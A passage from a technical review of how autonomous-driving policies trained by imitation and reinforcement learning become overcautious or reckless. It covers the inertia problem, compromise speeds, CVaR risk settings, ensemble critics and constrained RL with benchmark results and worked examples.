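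The benchmark results are less clear. On NoCrash, the lead over imitation learning is one percentage point, well within the variation between training runs, although the car also drove slightly faster (2.71 against 2.51 metres per second). Implicit Q-Learning, an RL method that estimates returns conservatively, was both safer and faster there. On the Leaderboard, Decision Transformer averaged slightly fewer collisions than the separate models even with the highest target, which should have made it the most reckless, though results varied widely between runs. The toy task shows that optimism bias exists, but the benchmarks don't show that it causes a large share of crashes in more complex traffic. All the methods also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, so none had to handle perception errors.

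World action models, a newer design, generate the future scene and the car's action together. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *ReWAM* that these models usually still predict other road users as part of the scene, not as people responding to the car's plan. Leaving those responses implicit could make the models optimistic, though the paper does not claim this, or timid, as it did the robots that froze in crowds. The paper's own model, which represents the responses explicitly, has a PDMS of 90.6 on NAVSIM, against 90.4 for the best model it is compared with. NAVSIM's traffic does not react to the car, so the score is little evidence of how well the model handles drivers who do.

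### The inertia problem

A stopped car usually stays stopped for a while, so an imitation policy can learn to predict no movement whenever the car's speed is zero. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. Suppose a recording captures a 30-second wait at a red light at ten frames a second, and only the last of the 300 frames shows the driver pulling away. A policy that predicts no movement from the car's speed alone is right in 299 of those frames, so training does little to teach it what the light means. On the road, this policy keeps the car still, so the speed remains zero and the policy predicts no movement again, even after the light turns green.

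de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem: an imitator can perform worse when it receives more information. The extra input may accompany the demonstrator's action without causing it, and the training loss can't tell the difference. A developer can't simply remove the speed input either, because the policy needs it to know whether to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed.

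Codevilla and colleagues counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car applied no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours of the same kind of driving, and on most tasks the policies trained on only 10 hours did best. To reduce the failures, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it had to learn visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. Some cars still got stuck, but in a new town and new weather, successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

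The policy of a car stuck in this way has neither overestimated a danger nor given a crash too much weight, even though the car looks cautious. Better risk estimates would not get it moving, and the imitation loss contains no crash penalty to reduce. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that speeding a car up to overcome inertia may lead to collisions, so inertia and collisions have to be measured together.

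These older results come from small networks in simple simulated towns. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still describes policies that stop and stay stopped whenever the car's speed is close to zero. Evidence that the shortcut persists in 2026 comes from outside road driving. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight policy that copied its own last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. *MOON* (2026) found a related inertia in policies that navigate by verbal instructions. After a wrong turn, stored images from earlier in the trip kept them from changing course. Both results make it plausible that current driving policies have similar habits, but neither measures how often a driving policy fails to move off at a green light.

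### Compromise speeds

A cyclist ahead may cut in or give way, so a car could reasonably either stop or continue. Many policies output a single set of waypoints (the positions the car should reach at fixed times), which can express only one speed. Jaeger and colleagues found that such a policy chooses an intermediate speed. Their demonstrator used only four target speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 kilometres per hour), while the trained policy's speeds covered the whole range from 0 to 29. The policy slowed at green lights, which might turn red. It also slowed for a cyclist who then cut in, so it was able to stop in time.

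The researchers tested the effect of this hesitation by separating the path from the speed and having the network assign a confidence to each of the four speeds. When the car always drove at the most likely speed, it had 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, up from 0.70 with waypoints, and its driving score fell from 49 to 40. When it drove at the average of the four speeds, weighted by confidence, collisions fell to 0.83 and the score rose to 50. The hesitation therefore prevented crashes in other situations, even though it looked needless at green lights.

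Averaging the possible speeds is still a poor way to decide how cautiously to drive. With 60% confidence in driving at 29 kilometres per hour and 40% in stopping, the average is 17.4 kilometres per hour, which is too slow if the road is clear and too fast if the car has to stop. The average also doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be. A 10% chance of having to stop lowers the speed by 10% whether the car would be stopping for a traffic light or a child.

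Jaeger and colleagues also adjusted caution directly by changing the threshold of confidence in stopping at which the car brakes fully. Lowering it from 50% to 33% reduced vehicle collisions from 0.73 to 0.61 per kilometre and route completion from 98% to 96%. A threshold of 40% gave 0.78 collisions per kilometre, however, so part of the difference is probably noise. In some cases the network was overconfident about its speed, and the car braked a few frames too late behind a stopped vehicle. For the final version, the researchers subtracted 2 metres per second from the target speeds, which also slows the car on clear roads.

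### Training on the states the policy reaches

A direct way to address compounding error is to let the policy drive, then show it what a good driver would do from wherever it ends up. This requires an expert that can respond to any situation, thousands of times. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher trained by RL in a simulator. The teacher receives only a map and the positions and movements of other road users, so the simulator doesn't need to produce camera images and practice takes little compute. The teacher earns reward for progress along the route while the car is in its lane, and receives penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The drive continues after a penalty, so the teacher also learns to recover.

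The student, the policy being trained, drives through photorealistic reconstructions of real 20-second recordings. From the situations it reaches, the teacher drives on for a few steps in its own simulator, and the student learns to output the teacher's path. The student therefore also learns how much risk to take from the teacher, whose risk-taking was set by its reward weights.

Da Col and colleagues fine-tuned two existing imitation-trained policies on 1,669 scenes and tested them on 441 others. The policies were LTFv6, from the LEAD project, and VaVAM, which is built on a video-generating model. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays from a corridor around the human's path. Otherwise the score rises with progress and reaches its maximum at 80% of the human's route.

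| Policy and fine-tuning | Scene score | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Distance per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6, none | 26.5% | 10.2% | 0.23 km |
| LTFv6, imitation of recordings | 12.8% | 26.0% | 0.24 km |
| LTFv6, OPTED | 41.8% | 23.4% | 0.43 km |
| VaVAM, none | 3.9% | 18.6% | 0.08 km |
| VaVAM, imitation of recordings | 25.2% | 12.8% | 0.18 km |
| VaVAM, OPTED | 37.1% | 13.5% | 0.25 km |

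The results for LTFv6 show that a good imitation score can be misleading. Further imitation cut the average distance between its plan and the human's path, three seconds ahead, from 4.34 metres to 0.60, but its scene score halved. After OPTED, its plans were 1.67 metres off, but its scene score was more than three times as high as after imitation. Both policies also improved on a private set of test scenes after OPTED, LTFv6 from 25.1% to 32.2% and VaVAM from 6.7% to 35.8%.

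OPTED clearly reduced one form of excess risk, drifting off the road. LTFv6's off-road events nearly halved, even though the car drove further. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision more than doubled, but Da Col and colleagues explain that the distance between collisions stayed about the same. A car that no longer leaves the road early has more time to hit something. The LTFv6 results therefore show no sign that OPTED made the car safer around other vehicles. VaVAM's at-fault collisions fell, but plain imitation of the same scenes reduced them slightly more.

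Whether OPTED reduced excess caution is unknown. Progress counts only up to the first failure, so a higher figure may mean that the car drove longer before failing, rather than that it hesitated less. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so they can't brake for a car that stops without reason. Only frontal and side impacts count as the car's fault, so a needless stop that ends in a rear-end collision isn't penalised as a collision. Low progress is a common weakness of imitation-trained policies, and RL on simulator scores can fix it, but this test can't separate hesitation from other causes of low progress.

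VaVAM shows that an overly cautious plan can be dangerous. The policy does not receive the car's speed as an input. Fewer than 1% of the scenes in two of its main training sets exceed 50 kilometres per hour, compared with 22% of the reconstructed scenes. On fast roads it planned speeds lower than the car's current speed, and the software that turns plans into steering and braking then made the car swerve, sometimes off the road. Limiting braking and cornering together raised the score of the OPTED version from 37.1% to 50.6% without any change to the policy.

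Closed-loop training can also leave a policy too eager. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to reconstructed scenes with replayed traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of 2.0 seconds. The researchers suspect that a pace rule in the teacher and a minimum speed in the driving software contributed, though they did not test either alone. Making the car stop where the human had, and for as long, did not clearly improve the score, partly because replayed vehicles behind the car would hit it if it moved off late. OPTED's teacher also practised among replayed drivers, who never make room, so it could not learn when people yield. A student that copies it may wait for gaps that real drivers would have opened.

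## Can a risk measure work as an adjustable setting for caution?

Ordinary RL ranks actions by their average return, while the worst-case planner that Villaflor and colleagues built ranks them by their worst return. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) has a parameter, α, that sets where a policy falls between these two rules. A policy that maximises CVaR averages the worst fraction α of each action's outcomes and chooses the action with the highest result. At α = 1 it maximises the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it plans for the worst case. Some policies take α as an input, so an engineer can make the same trained network drive more or less cautiously.

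### The average of the worst outcomes

For a return Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of Z, the value that the return stays at or below with probability τ. When all outcomes are equally likely, the calculation amounts to sorting them and averaging the lowest ones.

Suppose a car at a junction can go or wait, and each action has 100 equally likely outcomes. Going returns 10 in 98 of them and −100 in the other two, which are crashes. Waiting always returns 6. Going averages (980 − 200)/100 = 7.8, so a policy trained by ordinary RL goes. At α = 0.1, only the ten worst outcomes of each action count. For going, these are the two crashes and eight successes, which average (−200 + 80)/10 = −12. Waiting still averages 6, so the car waits.

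| α | Outcomes averaged | CVaR of going | CVaR of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.8 | 6 | Go |
| 0.55 | 55 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.25 | 25 | 1.2 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 10 | −12 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.02 | 2 | −100 | 6 | Wait |

For α of at least 0.02, the CVaR of going is 10 − 2.2/α, and the choice changes at α = 0.55. Since the estimated danger is the same in every row of the table and α changes only how much it weighs in the decision, α is a setting for risk attitude.

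Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *ACREL* that CVaR at α also equals the lowest average return an imaginary adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the crash probability in the example from 2% to 20%, so the average return is again 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The car therefore acts as if crashes were ten times as likely. Unlike the shading that Allikivi and colleagues propose, this does not change the estimates.

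### Learning the spread of returns

An ordinary RL network can't supply CVaR because it estimates only the average. It would give 7.8 both to going and to an action that returned exactly 7.8 every time. Distributional RL trains a network, the critic, to estimate the whole distribution of returns. The critic learns from the relation

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′),

in which the two sides have the same distribution. Here s is the current situation, a the action, r the immediate reward and γ the discount factor, while s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. After each step, training moves the critic's distribution for the old situation towards the reward just received plus its discounted distribution for the new one. In many systems a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

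Critics can represent the distribution in several ways. One is to estimate a set of quantiles, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes. For the 10th percentile, training penalizes the critic nine times as much for guessing too high as for guessing too low by the same amount, so the guess settles where a tenth of returns fall below it. Another way is to divide the range of possible returns into bins and estimate the probability of each.

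The simplest method fits a normal curve, which needs only a mean and a variance and gives CVaR by a short formula, but it fits crashes poorly. In the example, the return from going has a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 15.4. A normal curve with those values gives a CVaR of about −19 at α = 0.1, where the true value is −12, and about −29 at α = 0.02, where the true value is −100. The curve overstates the risk at moderate settings and far understates it at extreme ones because it replaces two separate kinds of outcome with one smooth spread.

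### Changing α at run time

In an early test that used the normal curve, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019, *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*) trained a network to control a simulated car's acceleration as it turned left across oncoming traffic or merged onto a highway. In the turn, 80% of the other drivers ignored the car and 20% sped up when the car came near, and it could not tell in advance which kind it faced. A crash scored −50, an unfinished manoeuvre 0, and a completed turn between 10 and 60, depending on how quickly the car made it. At the start of each practice drive, the researchers drew a random α and gave it to the network as an input, so one network learned a range of policies.

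They had first tried to make the car safer by raising the crash penalty to as much as 1,000, but the car then often did not attempt the manoeuvre, as expected from Knox and colleagues' account of large penalties. For a single decision like the one in the example, a larger penalty and a lower α are interchangeable, since changing the crash return from −100 to −1,090 while still using the average also makes going worth −12. The difference in practice may come from training, because a network trained at bold settings as well as cautious ones keeps gathering experience of the manoeuvre.

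Tang and colleagues then made the traffic faster or denser than in training, in six combinations, and ran 100 left turns in each. At α = 1 the car crashed in 20% of the 600 turns. At 0.6 it crashed in 1.3%, and at 0.3 and below it did not crash at all. It completed every turn in which it didn't crash, so the extra caution cost only time. (Even 600 turns without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 0.5%.)

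There are two reasons to read these settings loosely. First, the published formula uses α where it should use the normal quantile for α. If the software followed the formula, the settings from 0.02 to 1 correspond to true CVaR levels from about 0.51 to 0.84, so they rank the policies from cautious to bold but are not fractions of outcomes. Second, the policy performed poorly at the bold end of the range. Under the training conditions, the network crashed in 15% of turns at α = 1, while DDPG, the ordinary RL method the researchers built on, did not crash at all, even though both should maximise something close to the average return. Part of the benefit of lowering α therefore came from undoing this poor performance at the boldest setting, although DDPG did crash in 14% of the harder turns.

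In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) objected to modelling returns with a normal curve because the distribution of returns in traffic tends to have several peaks. They trained a critic that estimates quantiles, again with a random α for each practice drive, and tested it at simulated intersections where obstacles hid some of the traffic. A separate safety layer checked each action against worst-case assumptions, such as a hidden car approaching at top speed, and replaced any action that failed. The policy earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 1 each time the safety layer replaced an action.

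No car crashed in the 30 test scenarios, whatever the policy, so α traded speed against abrupt interventions. With noise-free perception and mostly uncooperative drivers, the car crossed in 9.8 seconds on average at the fastest setting and 11.7 seconds at the smoothest. The measure of intervention, based on the squared jerk of the emergency manoeuvres, was 25 at the fastest setting and 10 at the smoothest. A rule-based policy that always took the fastest safe action crossed in 7.7 seconds but scored 84 for intervention. Kamran and colleagues picked the best of ten values of α separately for each purpose and each test condition, so an engineer who had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

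The ordinary RL baseline took 20 seconds and was slower than the adjustable policy at every setting. A policy that maximises average return should be the least cautious of the group, but this one was the most cautious. Risk attitude can't explain this, because both methods used the same reward and the adjustable policy has the same objective at α = 1. Differences in how well the networks learned evidently affected caution more than varying α across its whole range did.

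### When the model misses the crashes

A risk setting can't correct a critic that is overconfident because its experience contained no crashes. Suppose the critic in the go-or-wait example learned from experience that included neither of the two crashes. It predicts a return of 10 for all 100 outcomes, so the CVaR of going is 10 at every α, and the car goes even at the most cautious setting. The adversary can multiply the crash probability by ten, but that probability is zero and stays zero. Godbout and colleagues state explicitly that their adversary can change the probabilities only of events that could already happen.

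If the critic's crash estimate is partly wrong, the same α produces a different level of caution. When the crash probability is q and α is at least q, the CVaR of going is 10 − 110q/α, which depends only on the ratio of q to α. A critic that finds only one of the two crashes makes the car wait only below α = 0.275, half the correct value. A critic that predicts four crashes gives going an average of 5.6, so the car waits at every α. Correcting that underconfidence would require an α above 1, but CVaR is defined only for α up to 1.

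If a model underestimated every danger by half, the developer could compensate by halving α. Real errors are unlikely to be that uniform. With uneven errors, halving α would make the car too cautious wherever the model was already accurate, and the car would still proceed where the model had missed the danger entirely.

The learned spread of returns isn't a reliable sign of such gaps. Mavrin and colleagues show that while a critic is still learning, its distribution mixes randomness in the world with uncertainty from incomplete training. When they trained a critic on outcomes that never varied, its early estimates were still spread out only because it had not finished learning, and the spread then shrank to nothing. With outcomes that did vary, the two sources were hard to separate. A wide distribution may therefore mean that the situation is dangerous or only that the critic has had too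 little training on it. The distribution may also be narrow because the training data contains many similar outcomes, including in recordings where nothing went wrong.

### Treating disagreement as risk

An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can reveal some of what a single critic has not learned. The networks' predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) pools these predictions and calculates CVaR from the result, so disagreement counts as risk.

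Pooling gives a single network that predicts a crash more influence than averaging the networks' CVaRs would. Suppose one of five networks predicts a crash in 15% of outcomes and the other four predict none. The pooled crash probability is 3%, and going has an average return of 6.7, so a policy that maximises the average still goes. At α = 0.1, the pooled CVaR is −23. Averaging the five networks' separate CVaRs would give −12, because the CVaR of the network that predicts crashes can't fall below −100. In one simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, only one network in the ensemble had detected the danger. The average return stayed high, but the CVaR dropped immediately.

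RACER also limits the car's speed at the start of training and raises the limit only while doing so increases the CVaR. The car first learns at low speed, where mistakes do little damage, and moves to higher speeds as the networks' predictions about them converge. Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on a real one-tenth-scale car, which learned to drive a figure-eight course outdoors. The car failed twice during training, both times at low speed, and reached 3.32 metres per second. With SAC, an ordinary RL method, it failed four times, twice at over 2 metres per second, and reached 2.92.

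These counts are too small to establish much, but simulated off-road driving gave a clearer result. The table shows averages over five training runs, where a rollover counts as a failure.

| Method | Failures on flat ground | Final speed on flat ground | Failures on bumpy ground | Final speed on bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| RACER without ensemble uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
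| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |

Most of the reduction in failures remained without the ensemble uncertainty, but adding it cut the remaining failures by about 40%. An earlier CVaR method that fits a normal curve trained unstably and failed 253 times on flat ground and 445 times on bumpy ground. These results support Kamran and colleagues' objection.

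Higher speed and fewer crashes together suggest that excess risk can slow a learner down. Stachowicz and Levine think that frequent crashes waste the critic's capacity on rare extreme outcomes. But the task was unusually favourable to this result. The reward was speed alone, a rollover ended it, and there was no other traffic, so the experiment couldn't show whether the car would hesitate and block a junction. The networks could also learn from the car's own rollovers, whereas the members of an ensemble trained only on crash-free recordings may all predict that a dangerous action is safe.

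In the September 2026 preprint *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues trained a policy with five critics for simulated intersections without traffic lights. Disagreement among the critics and the spread of the worst returns together control a safety filter, which overrides the policy more strictly when uncertainty is high. Disagreement does not count against an action the way it does in RACER, because the researchers averaged the critics' separate CVaRs. They set α to 0.25. In the table, violations are collisions and breaches of traffic rules, and a frozen drive is one that ran out of time.

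| Policy | Mixed routes: violations | Mixed routes: frozen | Dense left turns: violations | Dense left turns: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| SAC with a distributional critic | 14.6% | 4.6% | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| SAC with an ensemble | 15.2% | 5.9% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| CVaR with an ensemble | 10.1% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| CVaR with an ensemble and filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

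Without the filter, the CVaR policy had fewer violations than the three versions of SAC and also froze less often, so its lower violation rate did not come from more hesitation. Adding the filter roughly halved the violations but made the car freeze more often. No two rows differ only in CVaR, so the results don't isolate its effect. Even the best version failed in nearly 8% of dense left turns. That is a high rate for any road vehicle, although Li and colleagues deliberately made these turns harder than the training traffic.

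### Reward already collected

A policy that maximises the CVaR of a whole drive may have to act differently in identical traffic, depending on how the drive has gone so far. Suppose half of all drives begin on a clear road and reach the junction in the example with 200 points, while the other half begin in a jam and reach it with none. The developer sets α to 0.5.

The worst half of drives are those that began in the jam, since even a crash after a clear start leaves 100 points. The CVaR of the drive is therefore the average return after a jam, and the car should go, because going averages 7.8 and waiting gives 6. A policy that applies α = 0.5 afresh at the junction in effect takes the worst half of drives that were already in the worst half, so it values going at 10 − 2.2/0.5 = 5.6 and waits.

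Researchers call this property time inconsistency. Godbout and colleagues address it by giving their adversary a budget of 1/α for the whole drive, which is 2 in the example. The adversary uses all of it to double the probability of a jam from 0.5 to 1. It then can't make a crash at the junction more likely, so the car goes ahead.

Practical methods usually ignore the past. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that the best policy depends on the reward already collected, but they train one based only on the current situation and future return. Godbout and colleagues also restrict the car's own policy in this way, and report that such policies can fall short of the optimum but typically achieve a high CVaR. Tang and colleagues prove their training rule only for worlds where each action has only one possible result, so the proof doesn't cover the unpredictable drivers in their own tests.

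The simplification may be an advantage in driving. After a clear start, the exact CVaR policy gains nothing by avoiding the 2% chance of a crash, because the drive would stay in the better half of outcomes either way. Few developers would want a car to drive carelessly because its trip had started well. However, a policy that applies α afresh at each step can be more cautious over a whole drive than the value of α suggests.

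### Where more caution stops preventing crashes

In Tang and colleagues' merging test, lowering α below a certain point made the policy almost no safer. The table combines results from their six harder traffic conditions, with 600 merges for each policy.

| Policy | Crashed | Merged | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 12.2% | 84.2% | 3.7% |
| α = 0.6 | 1.5% | 83.5% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.3 | 0.3% | 49.5% | 50.2% |
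| α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.3% | 92.5% |
| α = 0.02 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| DDPG | 3.7% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.6 prevented 64 crashes and reduced completed merges by only four. Lowering it further to 0.3 prevented seven more crashes but reduced completed merges by 204, or about 29 for each crash prevented. The researchers' reward subtracts 50 for a crash and adds at least 5 for a completed merge, so by that measure the lost merges outweighed the prevented crashes. Lowering α again to 0.02 prevented one more crash, a difference that could easily be chance, and reduced completed merges by another 273.

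The car froze only in unfamiliar traffic. Under the training conditions, the network completed every merge even at α = 0.02. It also completed every left turn at that setting in the harder traffic, so a value of α that works for one manoeuvre can make the car freeze in another.

The later studies also found a limit to how far lowering α helps. In RACER's simulations, a policy trained on the worst tenth of outcomes (α = 0.1) outperformed one trained on the average and had far fewer failures, but performance dropped sharply once α fell to 0.05 or below. (Stachowicz and Levine number α in the opposite direction, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.) Li and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1 and found the best compromise at 0.25. Lower settings generally reduced violations, but at the lowest setting the car treated normal situations as highly hazardous and froze.

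Estimation error is one likely cause. Li and colleagues use critics that represent each distribution with 32 quantiles. If these are evenly spaced, a CVaR at α = 0.25 is calculated from eight of them and a CVaR at 0.1 from only three. This fits their observation that very low settings made the uncertainty estimates fluctuate more. The lowest quantile would be at about 1.6%, so the estimate could leave out a crash with a probability of 1%.

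A very low α can also stop the policy from telling dangerous actions apart. In the go-or-wait example, going scores −100 at α = 0.01, the same as an action that is certain to crash. If every available action has a crash risk above 1%, the policy has no basis for choosing the safest.

The benefit of caution also depends on how safe waiting is. If waiting caused a rear-end crash in one outcome out of 100, with the same return of −100, the choice in the example would change at α = 0.285 instead of 0.55. With two such crashes in 100, no value of α would favour waiting. Tang and colleagues' simulated drivers adjusted their speed to the vehicle in front, and a merge that never happened scored 0, so their test probably understates the danger of stopping.

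Crashes on real roads are so rare that moderate values of α mostly add weight to delay and discomfort. At the earlier target of one crash in 50,000 trips, the worst tenth of trips contains one crash and 4,999 trips that were only slow or uncomfortable. Setting α to 0.1 makes the crash count ten times as much, but it does the same for the other 4,999 trips. Focusing on crashes would require an α close to 1 in 50,000, and the critic would have to estimate that extreme end of the distribution accurately.

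For the same reason, a developer can't convert a target crash rate directly into a value of α, whereas constrained RL starts from a limit on harm. The developer would have to test several values in simulation and keep the least cautious one that met the target. Tang and colleagues' results suggest the choice may not carry over to other traffic. In their own simulator, under the training conditions, the car crashed in 2% of left turns at α = 0.6. When they moved the same network to a similar junction in CARLA without retraining it, the car crashed in 24% of turns at the more cautious setting of 0.5 and in none of 100 turns at 0.2. Both Tang and colleagues and Kamran and colleagues leave it to future work to have the car choose α itself.

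## Can safety constraints and uncertainty estimates hold caution at a chosen level?

In constrained RL, a developer can state a target crash rate directly instead of searching for a value of α that happens to produce it. The developer sets a limit d on the expected cost of an episode, which is one practice drive. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or it might come from people's labels of unsafe driving. Training then looks for the highest return that keeps the cost within the limit. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, give the standard form:

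maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and γ is the discount factor.

### A limit on collisions

A common method turns the limit into a penalty that changes during training. The policy maximises its return minus λ times its cost. After each batch of episodes, the training software compares the measured cost C with the limit and updates the multiplier λ:

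λ ← max(0, λ + k(C − d)),

where k is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode and the step size is 50. If a batch has 0.03 collisions per episode, λ rises by 50 × 0.02 = 1.0. If a later batch has 0.002, λ falls by 50 × 0.008 = 0.4.

The multiplier acts as a crash penalty, but the developer sets a limit on the crash rate and training determines the penalty. When a policy crashes less often than the limit allows, the update lowers the penalty, so the policy can take more risk until it reaches the limit or can't increase its return any further.

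However, λ is a single weight for all situations. If a policy underestimates the danger at junctions with hidden traffic, the extra collisions raise λ and make the car more cautious everywhere. The limit also applies to an average, so if 1% of episodes contain a hidden cyclist, a policy that hits every one of those cyclists and nothing else meets a limit of 0.01. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) put the limit on the CVaR of the return instead, which gives bad drives more influence, but they tested the idea on simulated robots, not cars.

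Because collisions are rare, the measured collision rate is noisy. Suppose a policy's true rate is 0.01 and each batch has 100 episodes. About 37% of batches will contain no collision, and λ will fall by 0.5 after each of them. About 8% will contain three or more, and λ will rise by at least 1.0. These chance changes in λ make the policy less or more cautious.

The problem is much worse at the earlier target of one crash in 50,000 trips. A policy that crashes ten times too often would still have no crashes in 82% of its 1,000-trip batches, and λ would fall after each of those batches. To measure a crash rate at the target to within about 10%, a developer would need around 100 crashes, or 5 million trips, for each update.

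### Closeness as a substitute for collisions

Robots come close to obstacles more often than they hit them, so measuring closeness can give developers a steadier signal than counting collisions. For a small wheeled robot, Hu and colleagues used a cost that is 0 when the nearest obstacle ahead is at least 1 metre away and rises to 1 at half a metre. A robot that takes 40 steps to pass an obstacle at 0.75 metres incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, or 20 in total without discounting. A robot that stops 2 metres short incurs none. If the limit is 10 and there is no wider or quicker route, the robot can meet it only by stopping short, so λ will keep rising until the policy learns to stop. The limit also no longer sets a crash rate, because limiting how close the robot comes to obstacles doesn't determine how often it hits them.

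*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewarding a robot for keeping its distance from people can stop it from reaching its goal. In simulation, a robot had to cross a busy area among recorded pedestrians. With no reward for distance, it reached its goal in 8.6 seconds but hit someone. With a large reward, it stayed at least 2.3 metres from everyone but never reached the goal. These planners used fixed reward weights, so we can't infer from this result how often constrained RL ends the same way.

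### A limit on predicted danger

Hu and colleagues limit a prediction of danger, which they call fear. They train several networks to predict, from the current situation and a possible action, the next situation and the chance of a safety violation such as a collision. Each network also outputs a spread for its prediction. Averaging over the networks gives a predicted chance ĉ and a spread σ̂, rescaled to a comparable range. Fear is

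F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the share of each part. The networks can also run on their own predictions to estimate fear several steps ahead.

With β = 0.5, a 40% chance of a violation with a spread of 0.02 gives a fear of 0.21, and so does a 2% chance with a spread of 0.4. A limit on fear therefore treats a well-understood danger the same as a scene that is hard to predict but probably harmless, and it could make the policy too cautious in the second case.

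Hu and colleagues use the spread as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, but they compute it by averaging each network's own spread, which ignores disagreement between networks. If half the networks confidently predict that a cyclist will turn left and the other half confidently predict a right turn, the average stays small.

Training maximises the return while keeping average fear at or below a limit F₀. As before, the multiplier λ rises when average fear exceeds F₀ and falls when it is lower. Every step of every drive gives a value of fear, so the signal is far less noisy than a count of collisions. But the signal is only as accurate as the networks' predictions. If they underestimate danger, fear stays low, λ falls and the policy takes more risk.

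The policy also hands control to an expert when fear exceeds a threshold, which drops if the networks have recently predicted badly. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The policy then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that its critics rate well above the policy's own.

Hu and colleagues add a separate penalty for collisions, sized so that a drive ending in a violation scores below any drive that stays safe, assuming that a car on a dangerous course will crash within H steps. This ranking doesn't settle how much risk the car should accept. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and λ = 0, their formula gives a penalty of about 10.6, while a long safe drive can earn almost 100. Under the indifference test that Knox and colleagues used, driving would score better on average than standing still for no reward, even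 with a 90% chance of an immediate crash. Preventing excess risk is therefore mostly left to the fear limit and the expert.

The main driving test used 100 scenarios from Waymo recordings that the policies had not trained on. Other vehicles either followed their recorded paths or drove more riskily, for example by cutting in. SAC is an ordinary RL method, and FNI-RL is an earlier method that also learns to predict danger. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

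| Policy | Recorded traffic: reached goal | Recorded traffic: collided | Recorded traffic: speed | Riskier traffic: reached goal | Riskier traffic: collided | Riskier traffic: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 9.26 m/s | 46.8% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 8.87 m/s | 63.8% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
| Fear limit and expert takeovers | 88.4% | 8.8% | 8.79 m/s | 79.6% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

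Compared with SAC, the new method had 58% fewer collisions in recorded traffic and 70% fewer in riskier traffic, and it drove only about 5% more slowly. The car evidently did not become safer by stalling, because the share of drives that neither reached the goal nor ended in a collision also fell, from 7.8% to 2.8% in recorded traffic and from 9.4% to 7.2% in riskier traffic. As in the OPTED tests, however, replayed traffic hides most of the problems that hesitation causes.

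These results don't show that the fear limit holds caution at a chosen level. Hu and colleagues neither varied F₀ to see whether the collision rate changed with it nor tested the limit without the expert takeovers. They also moved the car to an unfamiliar route two-thirds of the way through training. Their method's performance dropped less than that of the methods they compared it with, but the expert that took over on the new route was a policy already trained there.

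The method also completed all 80 trials with a real wheeled robot moving at about 0.4 metres per second, while SAC completed 47. Eighty successes are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 4%. When another vehicle cut across the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly. After repeated fine-tuning, the robot learned to pass behind the other vehicle instead, so it had not simply copied the expert's caution. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be miscalibrated when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual, and they do not claim to guarantee absolute safety.

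### Acting on uncertainty in unfamiliar scenes

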